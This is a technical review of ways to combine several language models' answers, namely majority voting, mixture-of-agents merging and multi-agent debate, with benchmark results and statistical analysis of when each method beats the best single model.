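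To separate the two effects, Liu matched the voters' average accuracy. Each of the four models voted with its own repeated samples, and Liu averaged the four results. Liu compared this average with the results of mixed groups drawn from the same four models, with one vote per model. On AIME 2024, the mixed groups did better by 13.3 points with two votes, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, where the models were closer in strength, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points.

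A two-model vote should gain nothing at matched accuracy, because when two voters disagree there is no majority, and picking one of their answers at random gives exactly their average accuracy. The two-vote gain may come from how ties were handled. Liu's formula for vote accuracy counts a tie as correct if the right answer is among those tied. If the experiment did the same, mixed groups would have an unfair advantage, because their wrong answers differ more often and so produce more ties. The gains with three and four votes could be too high for the same reason.

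### When every model agrees on a wrong answer

Liu gives a formula for the probability F that all M models agree on one wrong answer:

F = sᴹ × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here a is the models' average accuracy and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The shared-misconception rate, s, is the probability that a model that errs gives the popular wrong answer, meaning the one other models also tend to give. The sign ∏ means that the fractions for each value of j are multiplied together. Their product is the probability that all M models err, and sᴹ is the probability that they then all give the popular wrong answer.

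The formula assumes that questions differ in difficulty, and k describes how much. When ρ is high, k is small, and most questions are either easy for nearly every model or hard for nearly every model.

For three models with an accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.25, k is 3 and (1 − a)k is 0.9, so the product of the fractions is 0.9/3 × 1.9/4 × 2.9/5 = 0.083. All three are wrong on 8.3 percent of questions, compared with 2.7 percent if their errors were independent. With a shared-misconception rate of 0.5, they give the same wrong answer on 0.5³ × 8.3 = 1.0 percent of questions.

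A wrong answer needs only two of the three votes to win, however. Under the same assumptions, the right answer gets at least two votes on 73.8 percent of questions and a wrong answer does on 8.6 percent. All three models disagree on the other 17.6 percent. Choosing one of their answers at random when they disagree gives an overall accuracy of 78.3 percent, while counting every tie that includes the right answer as correct gives 87.2 percent. That nine-point difference is larger than the vote's real gain over a single model.

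In Liu's data, four models gave the same wrong answer to none of the 60 AIME problems, 0.4 percent of MATH-500, 3.0 percent of GPQA Diamond and 14.3 percent of MMLU-Pro. The formula above predicts 41 percent for MMLU-Pro because it allows only one popular wrong answer per question. A version that allows several predicts 15.5 percent. Both versions require a set of questions with known answers, because all their inputs depend on knowing which answers are wrong.

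Liu found four unanimous errors on GPQA Diamond, not counting the two correct answers that the grader rejected. In one, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram. Adding another model that also answered per mole would not have helped.

### Why a vote often loses to its best member

Liu compared the vote with repeated samples of one chosen model. Chen compared it with the best member of each group, which is harder to beat. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a mixture of easier tests.

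Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found much the same with more models. Among 4,060 groups of three models, the vote beat the group's best member on MMLU-Pro in only 9.95 percent of groups. The figure was 4.68 percent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61 percent on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents. These figures are slightly biased against voting, because Kim identified the best member from the same questions used for the comparison. When Kim used half the questions to choose the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote won in 16.15, 12.81 and 3.42 percent of groups, respectively.

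A majority vote can do worse than its best member when the models differ in accuracy, even if their errors are independent. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and two others 70 percent each. Their majority is right on 86.8 percent of questions, because the two weaker models outvote the strong one more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If the weaker models were each right 75 percent of the time, the vote would only match the strong model's 90 percent. In Kim's groups, cases where only the best member was right were 2.7 to 3.9 times as common as cases where only it was wrong.

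Chen then compared votes drawn from six models of similar quality, with accuracies from 74 to 86.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, with votes among samples of the single best model, which Chen calls Self-MoA after a method for merging one model's answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 across the models and at 0.80 among the samples. With three answers on each side, the mixed vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average. It was ahead in all 60 random divisions of the samples, by 1 to 5 points, but the divisions reuse the same models and questions, so they are weak evidence about other models. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

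The two papers disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. Liu's largest gains came from adding other models to one that was not the strongest available, and Liu concedes that a vote does not beat its best member when the models differ greatly in ability. In Liu's programming test, for example, the four models individually passed between 81.1 and 93.3 percent of the problems, and their vote passed 90.9 percent. Where models are about equally good, both papers find gains of a few points at most.

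A vote across models is therefore most useful to someone who has several models of similar quality or doesn't know which is best. Grading a few hundred representative questions can show which model is best, and using that model alone will often do better than the vote.

### Choosing and weighting the voters

Choosing the most accurate models is the right policy only if their errors are independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves this for true-or-false questions and proposes a method for correlated errors. The method builds the group one model at a time, each time adding the model j whose answer Xⱼ gives the most information about the correct answer Y beyond what the current group's answers X_S already give, written I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S). It beat picking the most accurate models in tests on medical questions, general knowledge and film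 reviews. It requires questions with known answers, and the analysis assumes a combining rule that, unlike a plain vote, takes account of the models' error patterns.

Turkmen and colleagues also calculate how far a very large group could reduce the error rate. In their statistical model, each language model has a hidden score on every question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. If all the models have accuracy α and any two scores correlate at ρ, the error rate approaches

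Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.25, this is 14.7 percent. Even that may be optimistic, because Chen found that a statistical model of this type underestimates how often all models fail together.

Diversity measures can mislead people choosing models. One measure is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Kim found that this share, averaged over the pairs in a group, correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so a high score mostly indicates weak models. Kim recommends measuring accuracy first, then testing combinations of similarly able models on fresh questions and comparing them with the best single model.

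Votes can be weighted to give more accurate models more influence, but if the weights are simply the accuracies, two models at 0.7 still outvote one at 0.9. When errors are independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)). This gives the strong model 2.20 and the others 0.85 each, so the strong model wins even when the other two agree against it. Liu weighted votes by plain accuracy, and no result changed by more than 1.1 points. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting a single model's samples by signs of confidence, and none reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

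A learned consensus model replaces the vote with a program trained on graded questions. The program receives all the answers and information such as how similar they are and how reliable each model has been, then predicts which answer is right. Unlike a plain vote, it can learn when to choose an answer that only one model gave. But what it learns may not carry over to other subjects. Althoubi trained a combination of six confidence signals on MATH-500, but the combination brought no gain on the other benchmarks.

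Choosing a model before seeing any answers is harder still. Chen tested four routers, and none reliably beat sending every question to the best overall model. One router, GPT-5-mini with a summary of each model's strengths, chose that model every time.

### What a split vote tells the user

How the votes divide helps a user decide how far to trust the answer. Liu's four models were unanimous on 85 percent of MATH-500 problems and right on 99.5 percent of those. They were right on all 16 AIME problems where they agreed. On GPQA Diamond, they were unanimous on only 13 percent of questions and right on 77 percent of those.

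Disagreement between models can also show where extra computing is worthwhile. In another test, Liu asked two models first and asked the other two only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the accuracy of the full four-model vote with an average of 2.2 answers per problem.

Large panels usually show some disagreement even when the majority is reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent, equally accurate advisers split on yes-or-no questions, counting a panel as split if each side has at least two votes. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the panel is split 61 percent of the time.

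When advisers' accuracy is 0.8 or higher, a correct majority is more likely than a split, however large the panel. At lower accuracies, a split eventually becomes at least as likely as the panel grows. This first happens with 6 advisers at an accuracy of 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75. A split panel may still have a correct majority.

A narrow vote should still lower a user's confidence. With 14 advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall but only 84.5 percent of the time after an 8–6 vote. Under these assumptions only the margin matters, so an 8–6 vote is as convincing as two advisers who agree.

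Different language models' errors are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In a small exploratory comparison, Ding found 14 GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as their preferences for particular letters would predict. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated errors also made split votes rarer. If a panel splits less often than expected from its members' accuracy and the difficulty of the questions, its members may therefore be making the same errors.

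## Does merging several models' answers improve reasoning?

A system can merge several models' answers by giving them to an aggregator, which writes a new answer rather than taking a vote. The aggregator can reuse correct steps from failed chains of reasoning, but it can also drop a correct answer that a good judge would have picked.

### What merging can do that choosing cannot

Suppose three solvers work out the cost of three $80 coats with 25 percent off and then 10 percent sales tax, which is $198. The first solver multiplies 3 by $80 and gets $260, which leads to a final answer of $214.50. The second takes off $25 instead of 25 percent and gets $236.50. The third forgets the tax and gets $180. All three answers are wrong, but at each step two of the three solvers are right, so an aggregator that compares the chains step by step can reach $198. It has to compare the operations rather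 than the resulting numbers, because an early mistake changes every later number. If two solvers had made the same mistake, the comparison would probably have favored it.

*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that voting discards all the intermediate reasoning, including any correct derivation inside a failed chain. Merging can use such derivations, so it is not bound by the 1 − β ceiling.

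An aggregator can raise accuracy in several ways, and it is hard to tell in practice which one it used. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes selection, where the aggregator adopts a correct solution it was given, from synthesis, where it writes a correct solution that was not in the set. An aggregator may also just solve the problem itself. Only the questions that every solver got wrong can rule out selection.

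LLM-Blender, an early system published by Jiang, Ren and Lin in 2023, used one specially trained model to rank the candidate answers by comparing them in pairs, and another to fuse candidates into a new response. Later systems mostly instruct an ordinary model to merge the answers.

### How mixture-of-agents works

The best-known of these is mixture-of-agents, which consists of layers of models. Wang, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024).

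1. Several solvers, which the paper calls proposers, answer the question independently.
2. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all the answers from the layer before. The instruction tells it to evaluate them critically, since some may be biased or wrong, and to write a better response without simply copying.
3. Further layers repeat the process with the newest answers.
4. In the last layer, a single aggregator writes the final answer.

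In symbols, layer i produces

yᵢ = ⊕ⱼ [Aᵢ,ⱼ(xᵢ)] + x₁, and xᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ.

Here x₁ is the user's question, xᵢ is the text that layer i receives, and Aᵢ,ⱼ is the j-th model in that layer. The sign ⊕ means placing the models' answers in the merging instruction, and + means joining texts. The standard version has six open-weight models and three layers. The last layer needs only one model, so each question takes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 model calls.

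This version scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5 percent for GPT-4o, then the leading model. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions of the kind users give. For each one, a grader built on GPT-4 estimates the chance that the response is preferable to one from an earlier GPT-4, with a correction for length. The score measures a model's preferences, which have biases, and is weak evidence about reasoning. For example, one prompt asks how to become an author. The best of the six solvers' responses had a 16 percent chance of being preferred, and the merged response, which pooled their tips, had a 33 percent chance. Pooling improves this kind of answer, but it does not correct a wrong calculation.

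Most of Wang and colleagues' findings about the design also rest on AlpacaEval. With two layers and Qwen1.5-110B as aggregator, one solver scored 47.8 percent, two different solvers 58.8, three 58.0 and six 61.3, so most of the gain came from adding the second solver. Six samples from one model scored only 56.7, so using different models seemed to help.

WizardLM was the best solver but a poor aggregator, scoring 52.9 percent when it merged the six answers, hardly better than the 51.3 percent it scored alone. Qwen1.5-110B scored much lower when it chose one of the solvers' answers than when it merged them. But the merged text tended to overlap most with the answers the grader rated highest, so the aggregator was probably also doing some selecting.

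Wang and colleagues also ran one test with checkable answers, the MATH collection of competition problems. The best single model, WizardLM, solved 54.4 percent. After one round of merging, the six models scored between 45.6 and 58.4 percent as aggregators, so the best result was four points above WizardLM alone. Mixtral improved most, from 28.2 to 53.4 percent, but it still scored below WizardLM alone and may have done little more than adopt better models' answers. A vote over the same six answers might have gained as much, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

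### Merging samples of one strong model

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the merged answers need to come from different models. Its method, Self-MoA, merges several samples from the best available model. On AlpacaEval, six samples from WizardLM merged by Qwen1.5-110B scored 65.7 percent, compared with 59.1 percent when the same aggregator merged answers from six different models.

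This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that six samples of one model did worse than answers from six different models. The difference is probably due to which model they sampled. Their single-model score of 56.7 percent matches the figure they report elsewhere for Qwen1.5-110B as the solver. In that comparison, WizardLM scored 63.8 percent, above the mixed group's 61.3, so their own results apparently showed that samples of the right model could beat a mixture.

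Li and colleagues then switched to tasks with checkable answers, using three small models that were each best at one task. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and in CRUX, models predict the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, answering once | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
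| Best of 13 mixed groups, merged by Qwen2-7B | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Samples of the task's best model, merged by Qwen2-7B | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Samples of the task's best model, merged by that model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On CRUX and MATH, all 13 mixed groups, including those that contained the task's best model, did worse than that model did by answering once. Some of the blame belongs to the aggregator. Qwen2-7B solves only 53.8 percent of MATH problems itself, and it merged the answers of all the mixed groups. With the same aggregator on both sides, Self-MoA's lead over the best mixed group is 3.8 points on CRUX but only 0.1 on MMLU and 0.8 on MATH. Merging also did almost nothing for the strongest mathematics model, which went from 69.6 to 69.8 percent. (Its short context limit meant that it merged three shortened samples instead of six.)

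Self-MoA also has an advantage because it uses the model known to be best at each task. When Li and colleagues pooled the three tasks and sampled only the model with the best overall average, Self-MoA scored 59.7 percent and the best mixed group scored 60.0 percent.

To find out what matters in a group of solvers, Li and colleagues varied its members and the sampling temperature in over 200 runs. They measured quality, q, as the solvers' average accuracy, and diversity, d, with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of effectively distinct responses in a set. They then fitted the merged accuracy t to the equation

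t = αq + βd + γ,

after putting q and d on a common scale. (This β is unrelated to the co-failure rate.) An increase of one standard deviation in quality went with a rise of 2.6 points on MMLU, 4.5 on CRUX and 4.7 on MATH. For diversity the figures were 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Both helped, but a group usually becomes more diverse by taking in weaker models, and the loss of quality then tends to cost more than the diversity brings. The Vendi score also rises whenever responses differ, whether or not the models make different mistakes, so the equation may undervalue the kind of diversity that corrects errors.

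Merging answers from two different models did not clearly beat merging samples from one, even when the models were about equally accurate. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each score about 66 percent on MMLU. Merging six samples of Llama gave 71.3 percent, three of each gave 70.7, and six of Qwen gave 69.0. Chen found a small advantage for mixed groups of similar quality, but it came from voting, so it does not show that merging would help in the same way. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, though, adding Llama after 30 merged samples of Qwen raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model about 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5.

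### Results with newer models

The models in both papers date from 2024. *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (Kim, 2026) tested merging on 200 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. The aggregator, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the other models' final answers but not their reasoning.

| What Luna received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No answers | 46.5 |
| Answers from three weaker models | 41.5 |
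| One answer from a stronger model | 55.3 |
| Answers from three stronger models | 62.0 |

The stronger models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Sonnet 5.5. Giving Luna answers from all three raised its score by 15.5 points, but more than half of that gain came from giving it just one answer. In a separate run under somewhat different conditions, Gemini scored 61.5 percent by itself, so using Gemini alone might have worked as well. The stronger models also reasoned at high effort and could output up to 65,536 tokens, while Luna was limited to 4,096. Much of the apparent gain from merging may therefore come from using a better model and letting it reason for longer.

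Models can learn to merge solutions better. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to merge sets of eight solutions to a problem, rewarding it whenever its final answer was correct. The table shows accuracy on the AIME and Harvard-MIT (HMMT) mathematics contests when Qwen3-1.7B also wrote the eight solutions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
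| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Merging, untrained | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Merging, trained | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Oracle selection | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

Without training, a model instructed to merge solutions did worse than a vote on both AIME contests and barely better on the other two. After training, merging beat the vote on all four, by 2.8 to 5.4 points. These margins are unreliable because each contest has only 30 problems. However, the trained aggregator also beat the vote on all four when it merged solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-8B.

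The choice of training examples mattered a great deal. Zhao and colleagues kept every set of solutions in which the majority was wrong and added half as many in which it was right. Training only on sets with a wrong majority gave the model no examples of a correct one and left it at 64.2 percent on AIME 2024, about where it started.

Trained merging never matched oracle selection, so better selection could explain the entire gain. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier work by Qi and others in which merged outputs were often copies of one input, and argues that a model trained only to select can do equally well. Training a model to select also takes less computation, because a program can grade all the candidates in advance, whereas it has to grade each newly written solution as it is produced.

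Merging can also be repeated, with each round's outputs becoming the next round's inputs. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with reasoning chains from a single model. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's results with merging worse than they were before training, and that training designed for merging avoids this.

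The best evidence for combining different models comes from *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026). Across four groups of three models, its aggregation procedure averaged 1.8 to 4.3 points more than self-consistency with each group's best model. That is a demanding comparison, because the best model was identified with hindsight. But the procedure is more elaborate than instructing a model to merge the answers, so the result does not show that plain mixture-of-agents would do as well.

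### How a correct minority answer gets lost

A model that merges one correct answer with three wrong ones may return a wrong answer. *PoTRE* (2026) examined tasks on which wrong answers had outvoted a correct one, so a majority vote fails on all of them. Merging did better, but it recovered the correct answer in only 22 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model.

One reason is that aggregators partly rely on how often an answer appears. Kim sometimes gave Luna three copies of a single answer instead of one copy and two empty slots. The extra copies added no new information, but they lowered accuracy by 6.3 points when the answers came from the weaker models and raised it by 3.3 points when they came from the stronger ones. In an exploratory breakdown, copying the weaker models' wrong answers lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, while copying the stronger models' wrong answers made little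 difference. Showing Luna the models' explanations as well did not clearly increase the benefit of having different answers.

Other models' answers can also mislead an aggregator that would have done better alone. On MultiHopRAG, a test of questions about a set of documents, Luna scored 91.0 percent when it read only the documents. Its score fell to 80.7 percent when it also read three answers another model had written from parts of them, and to 74.7 percent when it read only those answers. On FRAMES, adding the answers to the documents did not lower the score, but replacing the documents with the answers lowered it from 65.6 to 47.2 percent.

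Details that appear in only one input are easily lost too. In an example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini had to combine three plans for a data system. One plan required the system to keep raw data for 97 days and to disguise personal details. The combined plan contained neither requirement. In another example, the model dropped a rule labeled in its source as a critical security constraint.

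When the inputs contradict each other, the aggregator may write an answer vague enough to fit them all. *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) warns that a model producing a coherent text can make an unresolved conflict look like agreement. It proposes a system that publishes a merged answer only if it can trace the claims to their sources, and otherwise reports the disagreement. That report may be more useful than the merged answer to a reader who wants to know whether the models' reasoning conflicts.

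A newly written answer can also skip checks that the original answers went through. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for grid puzzles whose judge may combine correct parts of several failed attempts. The judge writes the combined solution directly as a grid instead of as a program, so the system cannot test it by running code and does not detect mistakes made in drawing the grid.

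### The Sup system and other deployed uses

Sup, a commercial system, provides one of the few direct measurements of the effect of merging models' answers. It sends a question to several developers' models and gives a passage more weight if the model assigned high probability to the tokens it wrote, and less if the probability was spread over many alternatives. The models also check each other's passages, and Sup assembles the final answer from the passages that pass these checks. If the models disagree strongly or confidence is low, it tries again.

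The paper *Beyond Self-Checking* reports that the system scored 52.15 percent on 1,369 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 44.74 percent. Choosing among the models' answers by confidence, without merging them, would have scored 49.23 percent. Selection therefore accounts for about 4.5 of the 7.4 percentage points gained over the best single model, and merging for the other 2.9, or about 40 questions.

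Sup correctly answered only three questions that every model had got wrong, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. The rest of the gain from merging came on questions that at least one model got right, so a better method of selecting one model's answer could have matched it. Even those three correct answers may not have come from joining valid fragments. Sup AI, the company behind the system, reports that no model solved 575 of the questions. One more attempt at that many questions might produce three correct answers even without merging.

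Sup correctly answered about 90 percent of the questions that at least one model had solved, which is impressive if the comparison is sound. The single models also had web search and retries, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers. But the models did not all answer the same questions, and Gemini's score covers 1,332 questions. Sup AI's description of the test omits the number of model calls per question, so it is unclear how Sup would compare with repeated samples of Gemini at the same cost.

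In *Sup AI*, a product announcement, Mueller says the system runs several models in parallel from a choice of 339 and merges their answers by confidence. The company behind the system sells access to it. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an automated research system that uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Google. The paper calls this mixture-of-agents, but the system uses the best-performing models for particular parts of the work, which is closer to a division of labor than to merging answers to one question. According to the paper, the approach will probably become less necessary as models improve.

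Sup's lead over single models did not last long. By May 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed Claude Mythos Preview at 64.7 percent, more than 12 points above Sup. Developers report these scores themselves and test conditions may differ, but the gap is larger than Sup's lead over Gemini had been. A group that included the newer model might do better still, if the other models' answers did not lower the group's score.

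## Do models correct each other by debating?

In a debate, all the models read each other's reasoning and revise their own answers, often more than once. An aggregator instead reads the other models' answers and writes the final answer itself. Debate may lead a model to correct a mistake after reading a sound argument, but it may also lead a model to give up a correct answer.

### How a debate works

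*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that most later studies follow.

1. Each debater answers the question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. Each debater receives the others' responses, with an instruction to use them as additional information and give an updated answer.
3. The debaters repeat step 2 with the newest responses for a fixed number of rounds.
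4. If they still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins.

Suppose three debaters attempt the coat problem. One correctly answers $80, and the other two take the discount from the old price and answer $84. A majority vote at this point would give $84. In the next round, the two wrong debaters may read the third's reasoning, notice that the discount applies to the new price, and switch to $80. Or the correct debater may see that the other two agree and switch to $84. Either way all three end up agreeing, and which answer they agree on depends on whether they judge the reasoning or follow the majority.

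Both things happened in Du and colleagues' debates between copies of one model, gpt-3.5-turbo. One question described a cube with a positive whole number on each face. Each corner is labeled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and the corner numbers add up to 1,001. The task was to find the sum of the face numbers. Three copies first answered 18, 1,001 and 31. After one exchange, all three gave the correct answer, 31. (The corner numbers add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. Since 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the face numbers add up to 7 + 11 + 13.) The correct debater was outnumbered, but the other two disagreed with each other, so it did not face a united majority.

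In another debate, two copies were asked how many people attended a concert if a report of 48 overstated the number by 20 percent. One correctly solved 1.2x = 48 and answered 40. The other took 20 percent off 48 and answered 38.4. In the next round, the first copy called the second's answer incorrect, but then calculated 48 × 0.8 and adopted 38.4 itself. Both eventually rounded it to 38. The first copy abandoned its correct answer even though it wasn't outnumbered.

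A debate can also produce a correct answer that no debater had at first. Du and colleagues paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard on a problem about downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. The download is interrupted at 40 percent by a 20-minute restart and then has to begin again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes and Bard 100. Bard had worked out that downloading the whole file takes 100 minutes, and ChatGPT used this in its revised answer, adding the 40 minutes before the restart and the 20-minute wait to get the correct total of 160. On 20 such problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

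With three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, debate scored 81.8 percent on arithmetic, compared with 69.0 for a vote and 67.0 for one copy. On a test of only 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K, debate scored 85 percent, the vote 81 and one copy 77, so debate's lead over the vote was four problems. Debate also used at least twice as many responses as the vote.

### How much of the gain comes from voting?

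When a debate ends in a vote, both the discussion and the vote can improve the answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by also taking a vote before the discussion. They used five copies of one model and averaged the results over seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

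| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five copies, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| The same, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each reads only some others, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central model, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The vote alone beat every form of debate on average, even though it used 5 responses per question and a two-round debate among all participants used 15. Longer debates did even worse in most cases.

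For Qwen, the vote's advantage came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99 percent and the two-round debate among all agents scored 76, and from GSM8K, where the vote scored 94 and the debate 89. On the other five benchmarks, that debate averaged 70.3 percent and the vote 69.1. For Llama, the vote was also ahead on those five. With three copies of GPT-4, debate and voting scored within about 1.5 points of each other on all four benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tested.

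Choi and colleagues' disagreement with Du and colleagues comes partly from how a program extracts the final answer from a response. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, Qwen scored 67.0 percent on GSM8K by voting and 75.3 percent by debate. When Choi and colleagues told the model to put its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0 percent and debate 88.7 percent. Some of the gain that earlier studies credited to debate may therefore have come from answers that were easier for the program to read.

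### Why discussion might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation. In their model of a debate, each debater assigns a weight to every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. When the debater reads a set of responses, including its own, it adds one unit of weight to an answer for each response that gives it. If the correct answer has weight a out of a total W, and c of the n responses are correct, the debater's new probability of being right is

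p′ = (a + c) / (W + n).

Suppose all the debaters have the same probability p of being right and all read each other. Then a = pW and c averages pn, so p′ averages (pW + pn) / (W + n) = p. Some debates move toward the correct answer and others away from it, but a debater's expected accuracy does not change. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

For example, a debater with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one is right with probability 0.6. This probability rises to 0.8 if it reads five correct responses and falls to 0.3 if it reads five wrong ones. The average over all possible sets of five responses is still 0.6. But the debaters become more alike because they have all read the same responses, so the accuracy of a majority vote among five of them falls from 68.3 percent before the exchange to 66.7 percent after it.

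The proof assumes that the debaters are identical and all read each other, or that they form isolated groups in which this is true. For different models, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group's combined belief, but only if every model has the same total weight, which makes them equally easy to sway.

A more important assumption is that debaters only count answers, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess carry equal weight. If each correct answer counted double, perhaps because sound arguments are more convincing, the expected accuracy in the example would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 in one round, and if each wrong answer counted double, it would fall to 0.51. So the proof shows that discussion brings no expected gain when debaters ignore argument quality, but it can't show that language models ignore it.

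As evidence for their account, Choi and colleagues report that the debaters' average accuracy stayed roughly constant from round to round. But the reported rounds appear to start after the first exchange, which seems to have changed accuracy substantially on some tasks. A single copy of Qwen scored 81.4 percent on arithmetic, while the debaters averaged 54.0 percent in the first reported round. One possible cause is the limit of 512 tokens per response, which could cut off a debater that discusses four other solutions before it answers. Even within the five reported rounds, Qwen's average on formal logic fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent.

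### Do debaters weigh arguments or count answers?

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied debates about logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The debaters, mostly different models, had to work out each character's role. They discussed one character at a time, revised their answers and voted on each role. A stronger model, such as GPT-5, broke ties.

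The group completely solved 69 percent of the four-character puzzles, up from 17 percent, and 36 percent of the eight-character puzzles, up from 3 percent. The tie-breaking model may explain part of this improvement, but the debaters' own average also rose from 35 to 77 percent on the four-character puzzles.

It is less clear that the debaters corrected each other's reasoning. An average of 35 percent is about what three models would score if one solved nearly every puzzle and the other two almost none. In that case, debate could raise the average just by spreading the strongest model's answers. Wu and colleagues do conclude that the strongest debater's ability limits what a group can achieve. Each debater also wrote about ten responses for a four-character puzzle, including its first proposal, and some of the gain may come from this extra work.

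How often debaters left a majority is the best evidence of whether they do more than count answers. Debaters that began in a majority that was right about a character ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. When the initial majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right 34.4 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0 percent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6 percent in one group. A model that only counted answers would leave right and wrong majorities about equally often. Flash-Lite came close to doing so, while the two stronger models left wrong majorities far more often than right ones. A sound argument may have persuaded them, or they may have found the error when they reconsidered the puzzle.

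Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments. Debaters that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90 percent of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55 percent of the time. This is consistent with good arguments helping debaters, but it is weak evidence that they do, because correct answers are usually easier to support with good arguments.

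### When different models debate

When different models debate, weak ones may mislead strong ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
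| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

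Debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 15 of these 21 comparisons, though many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.8, 82.6 and 93.2 percent on the three tests, and only one group beat it after debating. Even where debate helped, using the strongest model alone would usually have been better. Among groups of three copies of the same model, debate lowered the score in six of nine comparisons.

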